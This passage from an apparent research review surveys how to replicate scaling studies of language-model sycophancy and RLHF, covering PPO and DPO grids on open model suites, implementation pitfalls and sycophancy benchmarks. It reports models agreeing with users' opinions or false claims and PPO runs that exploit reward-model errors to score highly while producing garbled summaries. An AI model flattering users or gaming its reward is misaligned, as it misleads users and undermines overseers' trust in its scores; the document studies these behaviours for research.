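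Other tests need logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token, which can be converted into probabilities. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) read the scores of the answer letters with and without a user's suggestion. If the suggestion lowers the correct answer from 90% to 60% and raises the suggested one from 5% to 35%, the model still gives the correct answer, but its lead has fallen from 85 points to 25. A count of changed answers would miss this. Logits also help with base models that do not reliably answer in the requested form. Yao and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, wrote no answer letter on up to a tenth of some question sets. Any downloadable model supplies logits, but commercial services often restrict them.

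| Test | Logits | Several sizes | Stage checkpoints | Preference-trained versions | Training corpus | Suites to start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion sycophancy against size | Helpful | Needed | No | Needed, with base models | No | Llama 2, Tülu 3, tuned Pythia |
| Sycophancy by training stage | Helpful | No | Needed | Needed | Helpful | OLMo 2, OLMo 3, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 |
| Reliance on chain of thought against size | Helpful | Needed, on both sides of 13B | No | Needed | No | OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 |
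| Whether a model admits using a hint | No | Helpful | Helpful | Needed | No | OLMo 3, Qwen3 |
| Calibration and self-knowledge | Needed | Needed | Helpful | Helpful | No | OLMo 2, Qwen2.5; Pythia on easy questions |
| Influence functions | No, but full weights | Needed | Helpful | No | Needed | Pythia, OLMo 2 |
| Gains from RLHF against size | No | Needed | No | Needed, with base models | No | Llama 2, Tülu 3 |

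For several of these tests, using two imperfect suites is better than using one. OLMo 2 has a public corpus and models on both sides of 13 billion parameters, but it has only four sizes, so a V would appear by chance one time in four. Qwen2.5 has seven sizes, which lowers that chance to about one in 81, but its training data is not public. If the same-answer rate changed direction at a similar size in both suites, chance and a peculiarity of Qwen's training text would both be unlikely explanations.

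## Supplying the missing RLHF models at every size

The claims about sycophancy, reliance on chain of thought and the gains from RLHF concern RLHF models. Anthropic could test them because it had an RLHF model at every size. Pythia has no official RLHF models and Llama 2 has only three finished ones, so a replicator has to find RLHF models that other researchers have trained from an open suite's models, or train new ones.

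### Why the amount of RLHF matters

Ganguli and colleagues used models of eight sizes, each saved at 11 points during RLHF, for 88 models in total. They varied the amount of RLHF because earlier measurements had shown that it could significantly change a model's scores on tests of personality, political preference and harm, even at a fixed size.

One of their own tests shows how much the number of RLHF steps can matter. They asked the model whether a law student should be admitted to a class and compared its answers for Black and white students. When told not to rely on race, the 175-billion-parameter model favoured white students early in RLHF, treated the groups equally at about 600 steps, and favoured Black students after that. When the model also reasoned in writing first, it reached equal treatment at about 200 steps. With the instruction alone, assistants of this size stopped at 300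 and 900 steps would therefore have opposite biases. On a test of gendered pronouns, however, RLHF made no significant difference, so a replicator can't know in advance whether the number of steps will affect a new behaviour.

A suite of finished assistants gives only one data point per size, taken when the developer stopped RLHF. If the developer trained the large model for longer, a curve through these points mixes the effect of size with the effect of more RLHF.

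Open grids are scarce partly because RLHF is expensive. It usually relies on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. PPO typically needs three or four models in memory at once, and the model being trained has to generate new responses throughout. DPO avoids most of this expense, so open developers often prefer it. Paid access to a closed model doesn't replace an open grid. Bentham and colleagues point out that Anthropic's commercial service gave them only one size, and that the original chain-of-thought test requires adding a prompt partway through the model's output.

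### Partial grids

O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues' *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) covers the widest range of small sizes, with Pythia DPO models at 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B parameters. The 2.8B model card on Hugging Face describes one pass of DPO over the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data, and links to intermediate checkpoints and training code. Hugging Face's *pythia 70m helpful dpo* page lists a collection of 12 models, which fits one SFT and one DPO version at each of the six sizes.

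The SFT versions matter because O'Mahony and colleagues found that SFT and the later preference stage affect output diversity differently, so comparing a DPO model directly with its base model would combine the two effects. Ganguli and colleagues trained helpful dialogue agents, so the data suits a rerun of their work, but it is a poorer match for assistants that Anthropic also trained to be harmless.

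In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with PPO at 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. They released an SFT model, a reward model and a PPO model for each of four random seeds at each size, 36 models in all. These models only summarize Reddit posts, so they are unsuitable for testing how an assistant responds to a user's opinions.

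In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) used PPO on three Pythia models and two SmolLM2 models, all below 500 million parameters. Their preference data is synthetic. The preferred text is an ordinary passage, and the rejected text is the same passage cut short, the same passage with its sentences shuffled, or a passage from another example.

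The staged OLMo and Tülu releases cover larger sizes, but instead of RLHF they use DPO and then RLVR, which rewards outputs that pass automatic checks. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed OLMo 3 through three training routes and found that the stage at which output diversity fell varied with the training data. Models trained on worked reasoning lost most of their diversity of meaning during SFT, while DPO had a larger effect on models trained on broader instruction data. Each training stage in a grid therefore needs to use the same data at every model size.

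| Models | Sizes | Preference training | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 series | 8, from 810M to 175B | RLHF, saved at 11 points | Closed; one run per size |
| Pythia DPO | 6, from 70M to 2.8B | DPO, with checkpoints | No RLHF; stops well short of 13B |
| Huang and colleagues | 3, from 1B to 6.9B | PPO, four seeds | Summarization only |
| Haque and colleagues | 5, from 70M to 410M | PPO | Synthetic preferences; very small models |
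| OLMo 2 | 4, from 1B to 32B | DPO, then RLVR | No RLHF stage |
| OLMo 3 | 7B and 32B | DPO, then RLVR | Two sizes; no RLHF stage |
| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B and 405B | DPO, then RLVR | No RLHF stage; withheld pretraining data |

None of the open releases in the table, including those from 2025 and 2026, has several model sizes and several amounts of training and also uses RLHF on human preferences for dialogue.

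### Reproducing OpenAI's summarization result

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts, and reported that results improved with model size. Huang and colleagues present their work as the first open reproduction of this scaling behaviour. They chose summarization because summaries are short, which speeds up training, and because bad ones tend to have recognizable faults such as invented facts.

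Each Pythia model first trained on 116,722 posts with human summaries. A copy of the resulting SFT model then became a reward model, trained on 92,858 human comparisons between summaries. Finally, PPO trained the SFT model for one million episodes, or about 8.6 passes through the posts. Each episode consisted of one post and one new summary. The KL penalty was 0.05, 50 times the value that Bai and colleagues used for Anthropic's assistants.

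OpenAI searched for a good learning rate separately at each stage. Huang and colleagues used a single rate, 0.000003, for every stage and size, so they couldn't favour one size by tuning it more carefully. They then used GPT-3.5 to compare each model's summaries with the human-written ones, presented in randomized order.

Larger models did better at each stage, as OpenAI had found. Larger SFT models wrote summaries that overlapped more with the human ones, larger reward models predicted human choices better, and larger PPO models won more comparisons. The best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of the time. Both the 2.8B and the 6.9B models outperformed the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released.

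The evidence is strongest for the reward models. Their average accuracy on held-out comparisons was 62.8% at 1B, 66.9% at 2.8B and 68.9% at 6.9B, with a standard deviation between seeds of at most 0.4 points. Three sizes alone would be weak evidence, but the differences are large compared with the variation between seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

The win rates need more caution. PPO models wrote longer summaries than SFT models, and their win rate rose with length. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length, PPO still beat SFT at every length, so length doesn't explain the whole improvement. The 1B reward models also agreed with the judge, GPT-3.5, on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% at 2.8B and 77% at 6.9B. PPO therefore trained the 1B models towards preferences that differed from the judge's, which may explain part of the large improvement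 between 1B and 2.8B.

Overall accuracy also hides large differences between batches of test comparisons. The 1B reward model's accuracy ranged from 50.8%, about the level of guessing, to 77.1%. On the batch where it scored 77.1%, the 6.9B model scored 74.5%, so a replicator who tested only on that batch would have found the opposite trend.

### Details that can spoil a run

Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details. Many are easy to get wrong without noticing, because the code still runs. The table gives those that matter most for a new grid.

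| Detail | Correct setting | Result of getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Use a padding token different from the end-of-text token | SFT ignores the end-of-text token along with the padding, so the model may not learn to stop |
| Position of the reward | Read the score only at the end-of-text token | Scores at other positions have no training behind them and are almost always negative |
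| Unfinished responses | Give them a fixed score of −1 | Their reward is undefined, and nothing discourages rambling |
| Zero point of the reward | Shift scores so that human summaries average 0 | A score of −1 could be better than that of an ordinary finished summary |
| Dropout | Turn it off at every stage | Probabilities change between passes, which corrupts the KL penalty and the PPO updates |
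| Value model | Start it from the reward model | Early updates are poorer, and the assistant drifts further from its starting point |
| Long posts | Remove whole paragraphs from the end | A cut at a fixed length can stop mid-sentence |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It does particular harm in PPO, which relies on the ratio

ratio = probability of a token under the updated model / its probability under the model that wrote it

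PPO stops rewarding a change once this ratio has moved more than a set amount (here 0.2) from 1. The two models are identical before the first update, so the ratio should be 1. Leaving dropout on shifts the ratio away from 1, because the same model then gives different probabilities on each pass. Printing the ratio before the first update is therefore an easy test for this mistake and several others.

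Most entries in the table are based on how the algorithm works, but Huang and colleagues directly compared models trained with and without reward whitening, an optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch by their spread. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and had a lower win rate, but the two groups performed similarly at the same summary length. Two replicators who differed only in this setting could therefore report different gains from RLHF, even though their models were about equally good at any given length.

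### Whether larger models gain more

Larger models also have better SFT versions, so a win rate that rises with size does not by itself show that RLHF helps larger models more. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives scores before and after RLHF for a 2.8B Pythia model on the same summarization task. With GPT-4 as judge, the SFT model won 31.6% of comparisons with human summaries and the PPO model won 62.3%, a gain of about 31 points.

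They also ran three model sizes, which they call 125M, 1B and 6.9B, on Anthropic's dialogue data with three seeds each. From 1B to 6.9B, PPO's win rate improved more than SFT's, so PPO's gain over SFT grew. This is the closest open match to Bai and colleagues' claim, though it covers one step in size and uses GPT-4's judgement, whereas the claim was about standard tests.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found the opposite in larger models. They trained assistants of 9 billion, about 32 billion and about 200 billion parameters with the same reward model and training strategy. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on tests of mathematics, programming and science fell from 4.4% for the smallest assistant to 1.9% for the largest. The gain also shrank with assistant size with a 200-billion-parameter reward model. They call this inverse scaling.

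The two sets of results differ in what grows. In Huang and colleagues' pipeline, a larger assistant also has a larger reward model, while Hou and colleagues kept the reward model fixed. Their other experiments show that this matters. They trained the 9-billion-parameter assistant with two different reward models, and compared average scores on five tests:

| Training of the 9B assistant | Average score | Gain over SFT |
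|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.7 | |
| PPO with a 9B reward model | 52.3 | 1.6 |
| PPO with a 32B reward model | 53.5 | 2.8 |

The gain rose by 1.2 points although the assistant stayed the same size. Some of the growth in Huang and colleagues' results may therefore come from better reward models. But on AlignBench, a test of general preferences, assistants trained with the smaller reward model did better.

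The tasks differ as well. Hou and colleagues trained the reward model partly on whether answers to mathematics and programming problems were correct, and they measured gains on similar problems. A large assistant usually starts with a higher score on such tests, so it has less room to improve. Their result counts against a general law that larger models gain more from RLHF, but it is weak evidence of how people would rate the models' conversation. For conversation and summaries, the open evidence that gains grow with model size extends only to about 7 billion parameters.

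### Reward over-optimization

A reward model only approximates what people prefer, so an assistant trained too hard for a high score can exploit errors in the reward model and get worse by other standards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied how this problem scales. Hou and colleagues summarize the finding as a loss of true performance when training over-optimizes an imperfect reward model, and cite later work that observed the same problem in DPO-style methods.

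Two of the four runs for Huang and colleagues' open 1B models moved unusually far from the SFT model, to KL values of about 50 and 85. Both had a higher total reward than the other runs even after the KL penalty, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The summaries contained long strings of words run together without spaces.

The two broken runs had the highest reward of the four, so choosing by reward would have selected them. A replicator who trained only one 1B model could easily have got one of them. Two failed runs are not a rerun of the scaling result, however. A rerun would need reward models of several sizes, assistants saved at many KL values, and a judge not used in training.

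### PPO in very small models

Small models take little compute to train, so replicators may want to add smaller sizes to a grid. Haque and colleagues trained five models on each of three text collections, and only three of the 15 combinations improved significantly: the 410M Pythia model on children's stories, and the 360M SmolLM2 model on both children's stories and Wikipedia text. The 410M Pythia model became significantly worse on Wikipedia text.

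They suggest that PPO needs a fluent SFT model and an informative reward signal, and that these matter more than parameter count. They measure fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and their rule of thumb is a value below 20. Eight combinations met this threshold, including all three with significant gains, but three others showed no gain at all, so fluency alone was not enough.

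The evidence for this rule is limited. Haque and colleagues calculated their win rates from the same kind of reward model that PPO optimized, so the results can't rule out over-optimization. Their confidence intervals reflect variation between prompts in a single run, not between runs. The reward scales also differ between combinations, so the gains can't be plotted against model size.

Their account of engineering failures is more useful for building a grid. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. Some software also froze the added weights without warning. Training still generated responses and calculated a loss as usual, but the model never changed, so the measured effect of PPO was zero. A replicator could mistake this for a finding that RLHF has no effect.

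The second failure affected models below 200 million parameters, where calculations in bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, could push PPO's probability ratio above one million in the first few steps. Haque and colleagues fixed this by using 32-bit numbers throughout PPO. Without the fix, numerical errors would make RLHF appear to fail below a certain model size. The third failure was a collapse into incoherent text, which the team controlled by limiting extreme rewards, skipping unstable updates and restoring the previous weights whenever an update produced invalid numbers.

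### Why DPO is an imperfect substitute

DPO implies a reward for each response:

r = β · log(probability under the trained model / probability under the SFT model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Huang and colleagues tested whether this implied reward predicts human choices as well as an ordinary reward model does. They used the same comparisons in the same order, and DPO was less accurate at all three sizes and with all four seeds.

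They suggest several reasons, one of which can be illustrated with a small calculation. An ordinary reward model can raise a score by adjusting its final layer. With their β of 0.05, DPO must change the difference in log probabilities by 2 / 0.05 = 40 to give the preferred response a two-point lead. If the whole change came from a preferred summary of 32 tokens, the median length, each token would have to become about 3.5 times as likely. In practice, the implied rewards of both the preferred and rejected summaries generally fell during training.

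DPO also learns from a fixed set of responses, while PPO scores new ones that the model generates during training, and the resulting models differ. In Chang and colleagues' summarization test at 2.8B, the DPO model won 52.6% of comparisons and the PPO model won 62.3%, although the DPO model had moved more than twice as far from the SFT model (a KL of 37 against 16).

For claims about scale, the more serious problem is that the gap between PPO and DPO may change with model size. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Chang and colleagues found that PPO improved more than DPO between 1B and 6.9B parameters. A trend that is missing from the Pythia DPO models might still appear under RLHF. If the trend does appear in the DPO models, RLHF is not necessary to produce it.

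### Building a grid

A modest grid could use Pythia at 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B with four seeds per size, for 12 training runs. Saving each run at 11 points gives 132 models, which take up just under one terabyte at two bytes per parameter. This grid can test whether RLHF strengthens a trend. Testing whether the trend changes direction at 13B would require the same procedure on OLMo 2 at 7B, 13B and 32B.

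1. **Use one preference set.** Choose the comparisons before training, for example Anthropic's public helpfulness data, and use the same comparisons in the same order for every size. Do the same for the SFT examples and the prompts for PPO.

2. **Fix the reward-model rule.** To isolate the size of the assistant, train one reward model and use it for every run. To imitate a developer who enlarges the whole pipeline, give each assistant a reward model of its own size. A replicator who can afford it should run both versions at the smallest and largest sizes, which shows how much of the gain comes from the reward model.

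3. **Check the code before the full runs.** The KL from the SFT model should start at zero and PPO's ratio at 1. The trainable weights should change after the first update, and most responses should finish with the end-of-text token.

4. **Save intermediate models.** Ganguli and colleagues' 11 saving points, up to step 1,000, are a sensible starting point. A step in one code base may cover far more responses than a step in another, so record the number of responses as well. Huang and colleagues' million episodes, in batches of 512, amount to about 1,950 batches.

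5. **Match the amount of training.** The same number of steps can move two models by different amounts. Measure each saved model's KL from its own SFT model on a fixed set of prompts, and compare sizes at equal KL. If the 1B model reaches a KL of 10 after 200 steps and the 6.9B model after 500, those are the two models to compare. KL adds up over tokens, so report it per token as well as per response.

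6. **Repeat the comparison at matched reward.** Here the models to compare are those whose average score has risen by the same amount. This works only if one reward model scores every size, since scores from different reward models have different scales. Equal KL means that the models have moved equally far, and equal reward means that training has achieved equally much by the reward model's standard. A trend that appears under both is more convincing than one that depends on the choice.

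7. **Use an independent judge.** The reward model cannot detect its own errors, so a different model or human raters should compare the responses, with length held equal. Set a rule for collapsed runs in advance and report every run. If Huang and colleagues had dropped their two broken 1B runs, the average at 1B would have risen and the apparent benefit of size would have shrunk.

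## Rerunning the model-written evaluations: does opinion sycophancy grow with size?

Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models were much more likely to repeat a user's opinion. They tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters and found the same steep rise in models trained without RLHF. In reruns on other models, agreement with users' opinions also rose with size in Google's PaLM and some open families, but not in OpenAI's base models. On questions with a right answer, larger open models usually give in to the user less.

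### What the questions ask

Each item consists of a short biography in which an invented user reveals a view, followed by a question with two lettered options. In one example, the user is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP) who rejects the claim that most recent research on text generation is on the wrong track. The question is whether the assistant agrees with that claim. The sycophantic answer is "Disagree" because it matches the user's view.

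score = items on which the model prefers the user's option / all items

A model that ignores the biography should score about 50%, so 50% and not zero means no sycophancy.

*When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2023) describes how Perez and colleagues built the three question sets. The NLP set combines questions from 32 surveys with 32 invented identities, the philosophy set combines 109 topics with 9 identities, and the political set combines 17 topics with 58 identities. The model-written biographies vary, but there are few separate topics. With 1,000 independent political items, the standard error of a score near 50% would be 1.6 percentage points. If a model treated every item on a topic alike, the items would amount to only 17 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 12 points. The actual standard error is somewhere in between, and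 a replicator can estimate it by resampling whole topics instead of single items.

The 2022 paper reported that these scores rose steeply with model size and were similar after any amount of RLHF, including none. A thousand steps changed the score by less than 5%, so the effect of RLHF, effect(N) in the earlier formula, was close to zero. Perez and colleagues suggested that base models learn sycophancy from web discussions, where people with similar views often talk to each other. The finding that most needs a rerun is therefore the one about base models, which tests on finished assistants can only address indirectly.

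### How a preference for the letter A distorts the score

Small models often favour one answer letter whatever the question, as some of the Pythia models did in the chain-of-thought rerun. This can create or hide a trend if the matching answer isn't equally often A and B. Suppose that a model picks A regardless of content on a share p of the items, and follows the user on a share s of the rest. If the matching answer is A on a share a of all items, then

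score = p · a + (1 − p) · s

Take three models that all follow the user 60% of the time when they respond to the content at all (s = 0.6), and that differ only in how often they default to A:

| Model | Defaults to A | Score if A matches on 30% of items | Score if A matches on 50% | Score if A matches on 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Medium | 50% | 45% | 55% | 65% |
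| Large | 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

For the same three models, the score rises steeply with size on one test set and falls on another. Balancing the options removes most of the distortion. The score still rises from 50% to 60%, because the small model's answers don't depend on the content and it therefore scores at chance.

Asking every question twice, with the options in both orders, shows when a model is choosing a letter rather than a view. If it picks A both times, the replicator can count that item separately. In the example, the medium and large models would both score 60% on the remaining items, and the small model would have no items left. The replicator would then report that the test can't measure the small model's sycophancy, rather than report that the model isn't sycophantic. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of option order in multiple-choice tests, cautions that reducing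 order bias does not guarantee better answers, since a model can be consistently wrong.

Another control reverses the user's stated view and leaves everything else unchanged. The difference in how often the model picks A then measures the effect of that view. It is zero for a model that always picks A, and also for one that consistently favors the same opinion whatever the user's view.

### The rerun on OpenAI's models

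Soon after the 2022 paper appeared, an independent researcher tested models from OpenAI's API on the NLP and political questions. The scores below are for random samples of 200 to 400 NLP questions.

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| curie | Base, smaller | 48% |
| davinci | Base, larger | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base, larger | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT, larger | 53% |
| text-curie-001 | SFT on highly rated outputs, smaller | 46% |
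| text-davinci-001 | SFT on highly rated outputs, larger | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | SFT on highly rated outputs, larger | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF, larger | 93% |

The base models scored close to 50%, and the larger davinci was no more sycophantic than curie. Two fine-tuned models were extremely sycophantic, but neither size nor type of training explains why these two were. OpenAI used the same kind of fine-tuning for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, yet their scores differ by 35 points. A change in the human feedback data might explain the difference, but OpenAI never published enough to check.

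The researcher repeated the analysis in 2023 with cleaner code and two newly released base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, and reached the same conclusions. An OpenAI employee later reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4 on 1,000 questions. GPT-4 was far more capable than any model in Anthropic's 2022 series, so this result is strong evidence against the theory that base models generally become more sycophantic as they become more capable.

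These results led to a public dispute that included one of the 2022 paper's authors. Participants proposed three explanations for the difference between the companies' models.

The rerun averaged the probability that each model gave to the option matching the user's view, whereas Perez and colleagues counted the items on which that option was the more likely of the two. A model that gives the matching option 55% on every item would score 55% by the first method and 100% by the second. Base models might well behave like this, since their training rewards spreading probability over all plausible continuations. The researcher therefore recalculated the scores by Perez and colleagues' method, and they hardly changed, so the choice of statistic does not explain the disagreement for the models in the rerun.

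Anthropic's instructions end the prompt by starting the assistant's reply with a phrase saying that it believes the best answer is the one that follows, and then an opening bracket. The rerun had supplied only the bracket. With the full phrase, davinci's score rose from 53.7% to 56.7%, while davinci-002's fell from 53.5% to 52.6%. These changes are too small, and in opposite directions, to turn a flat trend into a steep rise. Davinci's 3-point rise is also smaller than the 4.7-point difference between two earlier runs without the phrase, the first of which had put it at 49%.

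**The meaning of "zero steps".** Before RLHF, Bai and colleagues had used context distillation to train their models to behave as if they had been given a long assistant prompt. If the zero-step models had gone through this stage, they would already have learned to act like an agreeable assistant, and their sycophancy would be much less surprising. But the 2022 paper calls them pretrained language models and attributes their sycophancy to the content of web text. A reader who raised the possibility dropped it after hearing of the lead author's reply to the same question, and called the result odd. The zero-step models were probably true base models, but outsiders cannot inspect the weights to confirm this.

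None of the three explanations worked, so the remaining candidates are the training text and its interaction with the prompt. If a base model's training text includes many forum threads in which people agree, the model is more likely to agree with a stated opinion, and if it includes many arguments, the model may be more likely to disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI used different training text, and neither company released it. Not all base models score as low as OpenAI's, since Yang and colleagues measured about 71 to 72% on the 2022 questions in three recent open base models.

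### Google's PaLM models

The strongest support for the original trend comes from another closed series, Google's PaLM models. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran 1,000 items from each of the three question sets on these models in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter models, and by a further 10.0% between 62 billion and 540 billion. Each step increased model size roughly eightfold or ninefold, so the rise per doubling fell by about half, from 6.7% to 3.2%.

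Scores rose with size in both the base models and Flan-PaLM, the versions Google fine-tuned on instructions. Flan-PaLM had no RLHF stage, so RLHF is not necessary for the trend. Instruction tuning also raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter model by 26.0% on average.

Wei and colleagues also asked the questions without the invented users' biographies, to check whether the models would give the same answers anyway. The models did not strongly favor the options that would have matched the users' views, so the biographies must have caused most of the agreement.

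The control doesn't explain why the larger models respond to the biography more. Wei and colleagues suggest that they may be better at identifying which option matches the user's opinion. If a biography gives only a political leaning, the model has to infer what such a person would think about taxes or gun control before it can agree. A small model that can't do this will score 50% however sycophantic it is. If this explanation is right, the rise in scores with size partly reflects better reading comprehension.

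A replicator can test whether poor comprehension explains a small model's low sycophancy score by asking the model which option the user would choose. If the model predicts the user's choice correctly 90% of the time but gives the same answer itself only 55% of the time, poor comprehension cannot explain the low score. If it predicts the choice correctly only 55% of the time, its sycophancy score means very little.

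This problem affects the team's second experiment less. They made 2,500 absurd addition statements, such as a claim that one plus one equals 956,446, and reversed the answer options on half of them. Without a user opinion, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected the statements nearly 100% of the time. When the user, introduced as a mathematics professor, said he agreed with the statement, all of these models, including the largest, tended to switch to the wrong answer.

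PaLM showed the same trend as Anthropic's models, so the 2022 result is unlikely to be an accident of one company's training runs. But Google did not release PaLM's weights, so outside researchers can't inspect the models behind either result. Wei and colleagues also kept Anthropic's prompt format and note that the results may not carry over to other formats. In preliminary tests, they saw no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Google's Bard, which suggests that later training can remove the behaviour or that the format no longer elicits it.

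### Open families on the same questions

Ranaldi and Pucci ran the three question sets on models that anyone can download. They found that agreement with the user rose with size in the Llama 2 assistants (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and in two Yi models from the Chinese company 01.AI (6 and 34 billion). On the political and NLP questions, the largest Llama 2 model scored about 4 points away from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the two smaller ones were about 8 points away on average. That implies a gap of only about 4 points between the largest Llama 2 model and the smaller two, across a tenfold range of size, which is far less than the rise in PaLM.

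Size made no substantial difference in two other families: Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates (7, 40 and 180 billion parameters), and Microsoft's Orca 2 (7 and 13 billion). Models in both families often disagreed with the user outright.

Ranaldi and Pucci attribute the contrast to preference training, which Llama 2 had gone through and Falcon and Orca 2 had not. This fits their four families but not the results from closed models, since the trend appeared in Anthropic's models before any RLHF and in PaLM without it. The families also differ in pretraining text, fine-tuning data and developer. With only four families, two that show the trend and two that don't, any of these differences could be responsible.

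The rerun also changed the test. The new prompt gave the user's belief and asked whether the model agreed, with "yes" and "no" as the options. The team swapped the order of the options to control for a preference for one letter. But the sycophantic answer was always "yes", so a model that said yes to everything would score 100% whatever the user believed. In the 2022 format, the sycophantic answer is sometimes "disagree", because some users reject the claim. Ranaldi and Pucci repeated the experiment without directly asking about agreement and report comparable results, which reduces this worry. They also departed from the original by running nearly all the models in compressed form, at 4 bits per parameter, and by matching answers against lists of positive and negative phrases. Neither change obviously favours larger models.

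This study therefore found that opinion sycophancy grows with size in two assistant families, as claimed in 2022, but by much less. It did not find this trend in two other families. It also didn't test open base models at several sizes with the original questions and prompt. Researchers could run that test on Pythia and OLMo 2 with little compute, because it needs only the probabilities of two letters and no preference training.

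### When the question has a right answer

Most recent studies of sycophancy test whether a model adopts a user's false claim or drops its earlier answer when the user objects (capitulation), rather than whether it echoes the user's opinions. They usually find that larger models are less sycophantic, the reverse of the 2022 finding.

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. In 100 debates, the model had to defend an assigned position while the user repeatedly disagreed without giving reasons. In 200 other conversations the user's question assumed a stereotype, and in another 200 it contained a false premise. The user then pressed the point with anecdotes, appeals to popular opinion and similar tactics. The main score is the average turn at which the model first departs from the expected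 position, so a higher score means more resistance.

| Model | Debate, assistant | Stereotype, base | Stereotype, assistant | False premise, base | False premise, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.65 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.65 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 2.12 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.90 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 2.15 | 2.35 |
| Llama 8B | 2.44 | 1.53 | 0.85 | 1.59 | 1.45 |
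| Llama 70B | 4.85 | 1.99 | 1.39 | 2.40 | 1.90 |

Resistance rises with size in every column for both families. Three sizes alone would be weak evidence, and the columns are not independent because they cover the same models, but the consistency is hard to dismiss. The Llama assistants come from different releases, 3.1 for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B, so newer training could explain part of their difference. The base models are both from 3.1, and their resistance also rises with size.

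The largest gains are in the debates, which may be the least informative test of sycophancy. The models had instructions to hold their position, so larger models may last longer because they follow instructions better. Hong and colleagues also checked how often base models kept their position in the second turn of a debate after taking it in the first. For Qwen2.5, this rate did not rise steadily with size, going from 71% to 100% and then to 89%.

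A larger set of factual questions gives a clearer picture of what improves. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 short questions to 14 open assistants from the Llama 3, Llama 4, Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 lines. Each model answered a question alone, then with a correct suggestion from the user, and then with an incorrect one. Their sycophancy rate counts only questions that the model had answered correctly without help:

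sycophancy rate = correct answers that turn wrong after a wrong suggestion / all initially correct answers

If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, but gets 150 of those wrong when the prompt suggests a wrong answer, the rate is 25%. The calculation excludes the 400 questions it got wrong without the suggestion, so a small model's lack of knowledge doesn't count directly as sycophancy.

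The rate fell as models grew. In most families, though not Mistral, larger models were also more likely to accept a correct suggestion after an initial error. But when the suggestion was wrong, larger models were not consistently better at recovering from their own errors. All 14 models remained susceptible and were least accurate after wrong suggestions.

These findings suggest how both trends could be real. A larger model has learned more facts, so it has more information for rejecting a false suggestion or accepting a true one. The 2022 questions have no right answer, and the user's biography may be the most informative part of the prompt. Better use of the prompt would then raise agreement with users' opinions, while greater knowledge would lower agreement with false suggestions. Ranaldi and Pucci's results for the Llama 2 family fit this account. The 70B model agreed with users' opinions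 more than the smaller models did, but the 7B model was more likely to accept wrong hints on factual questions.

The wording of the suggestion also affects the scores. Seo and colleagues compared 21 wordings. Saying that "we" think the answer is X, and asking what "we" think, reduced accuracy by 29 percentage points when X was wrong, while the next most effective wording reduced it by 16. Claims of expertise had little effect compared with other wordings. Changing the user's wording in a rerun can therefore shift the scores more than a large change in model size.

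*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion for sycophancy on medical questions. Sycophancy fell clearly with size in Qwen3 and less clearly in Llama 3. The study adjusts its score for erratic changes of answer, which were especially common in models below 8 billion parameters. Without that adjustment, a small model that changed its answers at random would look sycophantic whenever the new answer happened to match the user's, and the decline with size would appear steeper than it is.

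### Exceptions and mixed model versions

Some studies find no clear relation between sycophancy and model size. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) reports none on scientific questions, and notes that Google's lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted pressure from users better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SyPS* (2026), which measures how far social cues in a prompt change a model's answers, found the lowest sensitivity in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so size is a poor predictor of it in that range.

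Other correlations are less informative than they look. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of size in small open models that judge images of fantasy characters. The reported p-value of 0.002 implies only six models, and they come from more than one family, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of developer.

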